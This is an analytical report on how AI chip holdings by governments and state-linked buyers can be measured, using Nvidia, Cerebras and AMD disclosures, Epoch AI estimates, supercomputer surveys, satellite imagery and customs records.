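It is harder to explain how the five named countries could have spent so much, because their public programmes are comparatively small. The first phase of Britain's AI Research Resource cost about £300 million, and Canada's whole compute strategy is worth C$2 billion over several years. Together they come to less than $2 billion, or about 6% of $30 billion, and the two governments did not spend all of it on Nvidia chips within a single year. France's extension of its Jean Zay supercomputer, at 1,456 H100s, would have cost around $50 million at the chip's release price. Undisclosed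 military purchases could add something, but probably not tens of billions of dollars.

Most of the money must therefore have come from companies, and the companies based in these countries that buy Nvidia chips in large numbers are mainly private. Nebius, a neocloud listed in New York, is based in Amsterdam, and Nscale, another neocloud, is based in London. France has Scaleway and the AI developer Mistral, which in 2025 announced a data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The Canadian telecoms company Telus sells what it calls a sovereign AI factory. Singapore's Singtel comes closest to being a state-linked buyer, because its largest shareholder is the state investment company Temasek.

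Until August 2026, readers could only infer from the list of countries that Nvidia counted such firms in its sovereign business. That month, Kress said that the business ran "primarily through the regional neoclouds". She explained that a country can allocate land and power to a regional cloud company in ways it would never do for a foreign hyperscaler. On this account, a government may contribute a site and a grid connection to a "sovereign" sale and pay for none of the chips. In the same passage, Nvidia named Nebius, Nscale, Firebird in Armenia, Cassava Technologies in Africa, Yotta and Neysa in India, Firmus in Australia and YTL AI Cloud in Malaysia. It also included South Korea's LG and Hyundai Motor Group, both private industrial groups, and Noetra, which it described as Japan's national AI company.

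Nvidia did not say which of these firms' purchases it counts as sovereign. This matters most for Nebius, the largest of them, which signed a $17.4 billion contract in September 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from a data centre in New Jersey. Nvidia's public statements are consistent with two ways of counting the chips at that site. If Nvidia classifies all of Nebius's purchases by the company's Dutch headquarters, the sovereign total includes these chips, even though they are in the United States and serve Microsoft. If Nvidia counts only projects that a non-US government supports, the total should exclude them.

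The $30 billion figure is easier to reach under the broader reading, but still difficult. Nebius expected to invest about $5 billion in 2025, including buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and Nscale was much smaller at the time. The buyers behind most of the $30 billion remain unidentified.

A rough check on capacity supports the same conclusion. Nvidia estimates its revenue opportunity at about $25 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity for Blackwell, the chip generation that dominated sales in fiscal 2026. At that rate, the $30 billion sovereign figure corresponds to 1.2 gigawatts. That is equivalent to about 40% of the roughly 3 gigawatts that Nvidia's neocloud partners, including American companies such as CoreWeave, had installed worldwide at the end of 2025. The comparison is inexact because some of the chips sold by January 2026 were not yet running, but a sovereign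 figure this large would be surprising if the category were limited to projects with substantial government involvement.

Nvidia also supports some purchases financially. In August 2026 Kress described a revenue-sharing arrangement for neoclouds that struggle to borrow. Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anybody uses it, and lenders can rely on that minimum income. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the rent above the minimum. Kress said independent lenders still assess every project and Nvidia makes no loans. But when a regional neocloud buys chips on these terms, Nvidia rather than the state may be guaranteeing the sovereign sale.

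The category still probably gives a fair idea of how much business Nvidia does outside the American hyperscalers with companies that governments favour. It almost certainly overstates purchases by state-linked buyers, and it also excludes anything that a government buys from another chipmaker.

### Two new lines in the accounts

In May 2026 Nvidia began reporting its data-centre revenue under two new lines, "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise" (ACIE). Hyperscale covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. ACIE covers the rest, including neoclouds, companies with their own machines, and sovereign customers. Fortune (2026) said the purpose was to separate large cloud customers from everyone else.

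When an analyst on the May call asked for the reasoning, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said that AI data centres differ in what they do, where they run and who governs them, and that regulation or national security keeps some work out of public clouds. Three months later he made a more commercial argument, that investors could see the hyperscalers' spending but the other half of the business was "invisible to everybody".

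Nvidia's new split shows the size of that other half but not its composition. In the three months to July 2026, Hyperscale revenue was $48.7 billion and ACIE revenue was $40.3 billion. The ACIE figure combines sales for a university supercomputer, a bank's trading cluster, a carmaker's data centre and a neocloud renting to Microsoft. Neoclouds probably account for most of it. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to add about 5 gigawatts during 2026. At $25 billion per gigawatt, that would be worth $125 billion, slightly more than all ACIE revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. According to AlphaSense, the growth in the October quarter also came from frontier AI laboratories that had begun building their own data centres.

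Nvidia includes sovereign customers in its ACIE revenue line, so the line's fiscal 2026 total of $70.0 billion, on the current classification, is an upper limit on sovereign sales. If all sovereign sales fall within the line, they made up at least 43% of it, leaving $40 billion or less for all the private neoclouds, companies and laboratories that Nvidia considers neither sovereign nor hyperscale.

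Nvidia would also record some state-linked purchases as Hyperscale, such as chips that Microsoft or Oracle buys because a ministry has reserved capacity in its cloud. American national laboratories presumably fall under ACIE, but Nvidia's sovereign category excludes the US government. Sales to state-linked buyers therefore cannot be calculated from the two lines.

NVIDIA has already moved the boundary between the lines once. In May, it reported $37 billion for ACIE in the quarter to April, up 31% on the previous quarter. By August, it had revised that figure to $32.2 billion. NVIDIA explained in a note that it had moved one unnamed company to Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and had revised earlier quarters to match. Comparing the two versions shows that this company bought about $5 billion in the April quarter and about $8 billion in the quarter before. The change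 raised ACIE's reported growth between those quarters from 31% to 60%.

A change in how Nvidia counted one customer nearly doubled a headline growth rate. Nvidia disclosed the change because it affected a published line in its accounts. It publishes no such line for sovereign sales, so it could move a company of the same size into or out of that category without telling anyone.

Nvidia's announcements do not make clear which sales it counts as sovereign. In its results for the July quarter, Nvidia lists partnerships with SK Telecom, Naver and the Canadian investor Brookfield to build "sovereign AI infrastructure at gigawatt scale" in South Korea (NVIDIA, 2026). The Korean science ministry had no firm commitment from SK Telecom or Naver, among other companies. An outsider would call these private purchases, but Nvidia's description suggests that it may eventually count them as sovereign.

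### Billing address, shipping address and headquarters

Nvidia's accounts also divide revenue by country, which could help identify foreign governments' purchases, but the figures depend heavily on which address Nvidia uses for each sale. For example, an American cloud company might receive its invoices in Singapore and have the chips delivered to a server assembler in Taiwan, which builds them into racks for a data centre in Texas. The sale could be counted under Singapore, Taiwan or the United States, depending on the address used.

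| Basis for the country | Country in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore |
| Shipping address | Taiwan |
| Customer's headquarters | United States |

If the assembler buys the chips on its own account, a chipmaker that reports sales by customer headquarters records the sale under Taiwan, where the assembler is based. Sales for the Texas site appear under the United States only because the customer happens to be American too.

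Until fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported revenue by billing address. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 lists $23.7 billion under Singapore, or 18% of total revenue, making it Nvidia's second-largest market by that measure. According to the same report, customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and shipments there were less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion. Goods worth at least $21 billion were therefore billed to Singapore but delivered elsewhere.

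The gap between billing and delivery locations attracted suspicion because a concealed buyer might also have chips billed in one country and delivered in another. In August 2025 Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22% of its revenue in the quarter to July, and that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States. This makes the great majority of the Singapore billing look like ordinary corporate administration. It does not rule out diversion, because it does not show where the chips finally went.

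The same statement seems to conflict with the sovereign figure. Revenue billed to Singapore in that quarter was about $10.3 billion. If less than 1% of the computing part was for customers based outside the United States, then firms based in Singapore bought at most about $100 million of computing products through Singapore invoices. Yet six months later Singapore was one of the five main countries where sovereign customers were based. Either these Singapore customers bought late in the year, or they bought through distributors and assemblers that Nvidia billed in other countries. The second explanation seems at least partly right, given how chips normally reach their users.

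During fiscal 2026, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the billing address. Its accounts for that year list revenue of $149.6 billion for the United States, $42.3 billion for Taiwan, $19.7 billion for China including Hong Kong, and $4.3 billion for all other countries together, including Singapore, which no longer has its own line.

Nvidia's country table attributes at most $4.3 billion, or 2% of revenue, to all of Europe, Canada, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf combined. Yet its sovereign revenue was over $30 billion, and supposedly came mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Both figures can be correct because the table records the immediate customer, often an assembler such as Foxconn or Dell, while the sovereign figure is apparently based on the company that ends up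 with the chips. At least $25 billion of the sovereign revenue must therefore have been recorded under the United States, Taiwan or China.

This inference needs few assumptions, and it limits what readers can learn from the country table. A rise in the "other" line could mean more direct sales to foreign governments, or only that a European neocloud had stopped buying through an assembler. A government could also double its purchases through Taiwanese manufacturers without increasing the revenue reported for its country.

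The headquarters basis is still an improvement for some purposes, because it removes the Singapore distortion and is closer to the ultimate-parent test in several US export rules. But Nvidia applies it to the company it invoices, while the rules mostly depend on which company will own or use the chips. Revenue by end customer would be the most informative number for tracking state-linked buyers. Nvidia evidently estimates this, since it has published such a figure for its Taiwanese customers.

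### Cerebras, a supplier with two main customers

A smaller company's accounts can show much smaller purchases by state-linked buyers. US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much revenue comes from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total, but not to name the customer. The rules treat a foreign government as a single customer. The threshold was less than $8 million for Cerebras in 2023 but $21.6 billion for Nvidia in fiscal 2026, so a state fund could have spent $20 billion directly with Nvidia without appearing separately in its accounts.

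Cerebras is an American company that makes AI processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. In its September 2024 prospectus for a share listing, it reported that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with state-linked shareholders, accounted for 83% of its $78.7 million revenue in 2023 and 87% of its $136.4 million revenue in the first half of 2024. G42 had committed to buy another $1.43 billion of products and services and planned to increase its stake in Cerebras. A US government security review of that investment delayed the listing, and Cerebras withdrew the prospectus in October 2025.

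A new prospectus in 2026 showed that revenue had reached $510 million in 2025. G42's share had dropped to 24%, while 62% came from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the Abu Dhabi government founded. Together, the two institutions supplied 86% of revenue, almost the same proportion as G42 alone in 2024. Anybody who tracked only G42 would have concluded that Abu Dhabi's purchases had shrunk, although they had grown considerably.

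| Period | Cerebras revenue | From G42 | From MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi customers, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% | – | $65 million |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% | – | $119 million |
| 2025 | $510 million | 24% | 62% | $439 million |

Unlike Nvidia's accounts, these documents identify the buyers and give the amounts, but they don't establish where the machines are. The first supercomputers that Cerebras built for G42, under the name Condor Galaxy, went into data centres in California and Texas, and Cerebras operated the first of them on G42's behalf. The payment came from the United Arab Emirates even though the machines were in the United States.

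Cerebras had to disclose this much because investors in a company that earns most of its income from two related buyers need to know who they are, and a prospectus must explain the risk. The disclosure will probably become less informative as the company grows. In January 2026 it announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion, about twenty times its 2025 revenue. Once that contract makes up most of its sales, an Abu Dhabi institution could buy as much as before and still fall below the 10% threshold.

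The Abu Dhabi customers' $439 million in 2025 was also only about 1.5% of Nvidia's sovereign revenue for roughly the same period. Cerebras's securities filing shows that a chipmaker can disclose a lot about a state-linked buyer, but such filings cover only a small part of the market.

### AMD

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in GPUs, does not publish revenue from sovereign customers. In August 2025 it said it had more than 40 active sovereign AI engagements worldwide. An engagement may be anything from a conversation to a signed order, so the number does not show how much AMD has sold. In its accounts, the data-centre segment, which had revenue of $16.6 billion in 2025, combines AI chips with ordinary server processors and does not separate public customers from private ones.

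AMD also uses the word "sovereign" differently from Nvidia. In October 2025 it announced two supercomputers for the US Department of Energy, Lux and Discovery, under the heading of sovereign AI, and described a partnership worth about $1 billion in public and private money. Nvidia's category would exclude both machines because the customer is the US government. If AMD did publish a sovereign total, adding it to Nvidia's would combine two different groups of buyers.

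The usable evidence of AMD's sales to state-linked buyers comes from the buyers. Britain's Zenith machine is publicly known because the government announced it, and AMD's accounts would not have revealed it. Similar purchases by governments that publish less would probably go unnoticed.

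## Counts of AI chips by owner and by data centre

Chipmakers' accounts record the first buyer, which is often a server assembler. To find out who holds the chips afterwards, researchers can divide total sales among the likely owners or look for the data centres one by one. Epoch AI does both and publishes its methods in detail, so the weak points are fairly easy to find. The results seem good for a company like Microsoft but are much poorer for a government or a government-backed company.

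### From revenue to owners

Most chip designers do not publish how many chips they sell, so the ownership estimate starts from financial figures. For Nvidia, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) takes the company's reported revenue from computing products, splits it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. If H100s brought in $10 billion in a quarter, Nvidia would have sold 400,000 of them at $25,000 each, or about 333,000 at $30,000 each.

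Uncertainty of that size is realistic. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But when You and colleagues split Nvidia's revenue by chip model, they got about $126 billion for Hopper, which implies either a price nearer $30,000 or sales of about 5 million chips. Huang may have rounded heavily, and some of the revenue probably came from servers rather than chips.

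The researchers use different methods for other chip designers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so they estimate Google's spending with Broadcom and divide it by a price per chip calculated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, they start from about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data-centre campuses and assume that these are roughly half of all Trainium2s. For Huawei, they use the upper end of outside analysts' estimates for 2025, which ranged from about 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

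Epoch AI then converts the chip counts into H100 equivalents (H100e), which gives newer models more weight. For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips count as about 250,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data describes the next step, allocating the chips to owners. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers supply about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts estimate that Microsoft supplied about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024 and Meta about 9.5%. Data centres brought in 88% of that revenue, so dividing by 0.88 gives Microsoft about 21% of data-centre sales and Meta about 11%.

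Epoch AI checks these shares against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have shrunk in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI considered that implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

A share of revenue is also slightly different from a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10% less per server than smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI corrects for this with a simple ratio, where *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount:

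chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50%, hyperscalers end up with 3 to 6% more chips than their spending alone would suggest.

The evidence is better for two owners. For xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX, Epoch AI uses its own estimates of the capacity of the company's data centres. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and has since reported its capacity every quarter. From these disclosures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave held about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI checked this estimate by calculating what CoreWeave's fleet should have earned that year at typical rental prices. The result was $4.9 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Nobody can run the same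 check on a state-backed cloud company that publishes neither its capacity nor its revenue.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain input, such as the price of a chip or Meta's share, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. For Google's TPUs, the median is almost 4 million H100e and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. These ranges cover only the uncertainties that Epoch AI built into the model. They don't account for the possibility, for example, that Epoch AI misinterpreted Nvidia's phrase "large cloud service providers", which it takes to include Oracle and exclude Meta.

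Whatever remains after the named owners goes into a category called "Other".

### The hyperscalers' share and the remainder

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 25% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

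The 71% figure is almost a year old, and the market changes quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e, twice as much as in the previous quarter. Most of these presumably went to Google, which would raise the hyperscalers' share. But Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs that it will own itself, and Epoch AI expects Anthropic to take 10 to 20% of the year's production, so the hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen.

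If Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. Subtracting the hyperscalers (71%), Chinese companies (5%), CoreWeave (about 4%) and xAI (about 3%) leaves about 17%, or 3.4 million H100e, for everyone else. Epoch AI says that roughly a quarter of Nvidia compute belongs to unlisted owners. Nvidia chips make up about two-thirds of world capacity, so this gives nearly the same number.

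### Where state-linked buyers disappear

Epoch AI has no category for state-linked buyers, so their chips are spread across its existing categories. Britain's Isambard-AI and Germany's JUPITER belong in "Other". If a ministry reserves capacity in Microsoft's cloud, the chips count as Microsoft's. The Cerebras machines that Abu Dhabi institutions bought are not counted, because Epoch AI tracks only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips.

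Shared ownership also hides some public money. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial tests, because it wants to describe who controls the compute. When a technology company and outside investors own a cluster together, Epoch AI may count all of the chips as the technology company's. A state fund among those investors would then not appear in the data.

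The "China" category counts state-owned telecoms operators and private internet companies together, so it cannot be used to identify the Chinese state's chips. Epoch AI also assigns every Huawei AI chip to China, because it found no evidence of large sales abroad. If a foreign government bought a few thousand Huawei chips, the Chinese total would include them.

Nvidia's sovereign sales give a rough idea of how much of "Other" might involve governments. They made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of world capacity, so these sales represent about 10% of the world's compute.

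The 15% also covers only one year's sales, while chips stay in use for several years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Suppose that sovereign customers took 15% in 2025 and 9% in 2024, which fits Nvidia's statements. Their share of the two years' shipments would be

(3 × 15% + 1 × 9%) ÷ 4 = 13.5%

and two-thirds of that is 9%. Older chips would bring it down further, because Nvidia counted no sovereign revenue before 2024. Price has a small effect in the same direction. A buyer who gets no hyperscaler discount receives 2.5 to 5% fewer chips per dollar than the average customer, on Epoch AI's formula.

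A reasonable guess is therefore that everything Nvidia calls sovereign makes up 8 to 9% of world compute, or about 1.7 million H100e. That would be half of "Other" if Epoch AI is right that sovereign projects overlap little with the hyperscalers.

Only a small part of this can be traced to government machines. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the extension of France's Jean Zay have about 31,000 H100-class chips between them. South Korea's 13,100 government GPUs add at most another 33,000 H100e, even if all are Blackwells. Together these come to less than 2% of "Other". There are other public machines, but it would take a great many to reach 1.7 million. According to Epoch AI, non-US neoclouds own many of the sovereign projects.

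### Counting the same chips twice

These categories overlap, so adding them together counts some chips more than once. For example, a European neocloud might buy 40,000 Blackwell chips (100,000 H100e) for a site that its government has provided, then rent the whole cluster to an American AI laboratory. The same chips could then appear in four different totals.

| Total | Why the chips are in it | H100e |
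|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sovereign sales | A government supported the project | 100,000 |
| Neocloud fleets | The neocloud owns the chips | 100,000 |
| The national AI programme | The site is in the country | 100,000 |
| Compute used by AI laboratories | The laboratory rents the chips | 100,000 |

An analyst who added up the column would report 400,000 H100e instead of 100,000.

Few people would make all of these mistakes at once, but those in the first two rows are easy to make. Epoch AI lists both neoclouds and sovereign projects as kinds of "Other" owner, and it thinks neoclouds may hold most of the unlisted Nvidia compute, which would be at least 1.7 million H100e. Adding 1.7 million for sovereign projects would use up all of "Other" and leave nothing for the US national laboratories or for Tesla, which says it has 120,000 H100e. The two estimates are compatible only if many of the chips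 belong to both groups.

The fourth row matters because the companies that use the most compute often own very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025.

| AI developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
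| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The estimate for OpenAI relies on the company's disclosures of its electrical capacity, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The range for Google DeepMind is much wider because Google does not say how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. By the median estimates, DeepMind uses about a third of the chips Google owns.

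The five developers used about 6.1 million H100e in total. The owners' figures already include all of these chips, so adding the two sets of figures together would overstate the world total by about 30%.

It is also not always clear which company is using a chip. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own products, on chips that OpenAI may be unable to reassign. According to Epoch AI, a developer's figure changes by around 10 to 25% depending on which company is credited with this kind of compute.

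None of the five is a state-linked developer. A government-founded university that rented 20,000 chips from Amazon would not appear among the users.

### A survey of AI supercomputers

The other approach is to list individual machines. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, news reports and existing lists for systems that could train large AI models on a single campus. They included a system if, when it started running, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. This threshold rises quickly. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new national machine needed about 2,000 comparable chips to qualify.

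Pilz and colleagues found about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, which they estimate hold only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage varies by company, as they found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

Unlike Epoch AI's ownership estimate, this dataset distinguishes between public and private owners. A system is private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university does. It is "public/private" if it has owners of both kinds, or if a government provided more than 25% of the funding for a private project.

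The rule works well for a university supercomputer but is less clear for a state-owned company. Swisscom's machines, for instance, would presumably count as private. A state guarantee for a private company's loan is not funding in the ordinary sense, and neither is a gift of land or a grid connection. Many state-linked buyers would therefore be counted as private owners.

On these definitions, the private share of performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of leading company systems also grew faster, by a factor of 2.7 a year compared with 1.9 for leading public ones. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

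The direction of this change is convincing, but the 15% is probably too high. Governments publicise their supercomputers much more than companies do, as Pilz and colleagues point out, so public machines are easier to find. If the survey found every public machine and missed only private ones, public machines would hold 15% of the 10 to 20% of world capacity that the survey covers, or 1.5 to 3% of the world total. The true share presumably lies between that and 15%.

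In March 2025, about 75% of the performance in the dataset was located in the United States and about 15% in China. CSET gives the same percentages for the compute that each country *controls*. CSET probably took them from this survey. If so, the data do not support the word "control", because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, a machine's location does not establish who owns it or who can use it.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The 75% and 15% refer to 16-bit arithmetic and imply a ratio of five to one. In H100e, the same machines come to 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, or nearly eight to one, probably because more of the Chinese systems use chips without 8-bit arithmetic, which count for less in H100e. The European Union had 50,000 H100e.

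### Satellite images and building permits

Pilz and colleagues depended on what owners chose to announce. Epoch AI's newer database of AI data centres relies less on announcements, because a large data centre is hard to hide. The database's *Methodology* explains how analysts identify a site from its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, and then work out how much computing it can support.

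Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates the power of the machines inside. Analysts count the cooling units on a satellite image, measure their fans and apply these formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power that uses Nvidia B200s would hold about 48,000 of them, or 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This estimate multiplies each B200's power draw of 1,200 watts by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network.

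The method's accuracy varies between sites. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

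The database opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the world's delivered compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of delivered compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

Most of the sites are in the United States, so Epoch AI sets a lower size requirement for sites in other countries. It recently estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Sites outside the United States are still harder to study because many local authorities do not publish permits.

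Public research machines are also small. CoreWeave's disclosures imply about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power for each H100. At that rate, Isambard-AI needs about 8 megawatts and JUPITER about 35. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and a supercomputer in an existing university building may add little that shows up in satellite images. The method should work much better for the largest state-backed projects, which need new buildings and new substations.

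Even a perfect image of a site does not show who owns the chips. The Stargate campus at Abilene in Texas is one of the best-documented data centres in the world. The developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and OpenAI is the main user. A permit might name Crusoe but is unlikely to name OpenAI. Epoch AI says that data centres' rental arrangements are often secret. It would be much harder to work out who owns and uses the chips at a state-backed site with a similar structure and fewer press reports.

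The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres with satellite images. It sells its results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders cannot check them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and does not count them again under tenants. It also separates chips that are deployed, being installed and merely announced, which would prevent much of the confusion over South Korea's 260,000 chips.

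### Territory, cloud provider and chipmaker

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, from Oxford and Aalto, use a three-level test to grade countries on compute sovereignty instead of counting chips. Applying the test to individual machines separates cases that a national total would combine.

| Machine | Country | On its territory? | Domestic owner or provider? | Domestic chipmaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
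| Isambard-AI | Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fastweb's supercomputer | Italy | Yes | No, Swiss parent | No |
| The first Condor Galaxy machines, built for G42 | United Arab Emirates | No | Yes, though Cerebras operated the first | No |
| An American cloud company's data centre in Paris | France | Yes | No | No |

A country can meet one level without meeting another. The Condor Galaxy machines had an Emirati owner but were outside the Emirates, while Fastweb's chips were in Italy but had a foreign owner. For almost every country outside the United States and China, the answer at the third level is no, whichever of the leading suppliers it chooses.

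None of the levels depends on state involvement, so a private French cloud company with a data centre in France gets the same grades as the publicly financed Jean Zay.

### How each method treats one public machine

JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, shows how differently the methods can treat the same chips.

| | Ownership estimate (Epoch AI) | Supercomputer survey (Pilz and colleagues) | Data-centre database (Epoch AI) |
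|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Sales by five chip designers | Public reports of each machine | Satellite images, permits and company statements |
| Coverage | All estimated sales of their main AI chips | 10–20% of capacity | 46% of compute (range 30–79%) |
| When chips enter the count | At sale, often to an assembler | When the machine starts running | When part of the site starts running |
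| Latest results | End of 2025 | March 2025 | December 2026 |
| Treatment of JUPITER | Part of "Other" | Public, but it opened too late for the published shares | At about 35 megawatts, easy to miss |

Of the three counts, only the ownership estimate should include JUPITER's chips, but no one can identify them in it. The survey would have classified JUPITER correctly if the machine had opened seven months earlier.

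The difference in timing matters because world compute has been growing by a factor of about 2.6 a year, or 27% a quarter. If chips take one quarter to go from the chipmaker's sale to use in a data centre, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The delay can be much longer for state-linked buyers, as it was in South Korea.

The ownership and data-centre estimates are not independent, so agreement between them would do less to confirm either. Epoch AI uses data-centre capacity to estimate what xAI and Amazon own. When it does not know which chips are in a building, it infers them from what the owner is thought to have bought. An error in one estimate can carry over into the other. Epoch AI usually has no list of purchases for an owner in "Other", so it has to take the chip type at a state-linked site from an announcement.

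Satellite images are probably most useful for checking whether a promised project is being built at all. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Anyone can use them to follow the construction of South Korea's National AI Computing Centre without asking the ministry. The images will not show how many chips have arrived or how many are Nvidia's.

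## Customs records of where AI chips go

Nearly every AI chip crosses at least one border between a factory in Taiwan and a data centre, and at each crossing someone must declare the shipment's contents and value to customs. Many governments publish monthly totals from these declarations. The totals include shipments to countries whose data centres nobody has photographed and to buyers that publish no accounts. But governments collect this data to charge duty and measure trade, and AI chips are among the hardest goods to identify in the totals.

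### What a customs declaration contains

A customs declaration gives a product code, a value, a quantity or weight, and one or more countries. The code comes from the Harmonized System, an international list of goods, and its first six digits mean the same thing almost everywhere. Exporters normally declare the value of the goods at their own border, while most countries' import figures also include freight and insurance, so the recorded value of a shipment is usually a few per cent higher in import data than in export data.

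The country listed in a customs record can mean several things. Suppose a dealer in Singapore sells a Taiwanese server to a company in Jakarta. The country of origin, where the server was made, is Taiwan. The country of consignment, where it was shipped from, is Singapore. Taiwan may also record Singapore as the export destination if the exporter knew of no later one. Most countries, including China, publish imports by origin and exports by last known destination.

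If a server clears customs in Singapore and is then shipped to another country, Singapore records it as an import and then as a re-export, and world trade totals include it twice. If it only changes planes there, it is in transit and normally counts as neither. Countries also differ in how they count goods in free zones, which are areas, often at ports and airports, where companies can store or process goods without paying duty. Some countries record an import when goods enter the zone, and others only when the goods leave it for the domestic market.

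Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport show how easily AI servers can be left out of trade statistics. In October 2026, customs officers found 30 AI servers in the airport's free trade zone, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The paperwork listed them as electric components. They were due to leave for another Asian country without the permit that Malaysia has required since 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that four months earlier, officers had seized 72 servers labeled "computer components". If officers had not opened the boxes, Malaysia's trade figures would have recorded the servers as components or not at all.

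### One chip under several codes

The six-digit system has no code for AI chips. The same processor can change code each time a manufacturer builds it into something larger.

| Code | Typical AI product | What else falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | A packaged processor | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
| 8473.30 | An accelerator board | Other computer parts |
| 8471.50 | A server | Ordinary servers and processing units |
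| 8471.80 | Some graphics cards and other units | Miscellaneous computer equipment |

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia classifies its servers under customs code 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30. It also says that customs codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Laptops have their own six-digit code, but much public discussion uses the broader four-digit heading 8471, which covers both servers and laptops.

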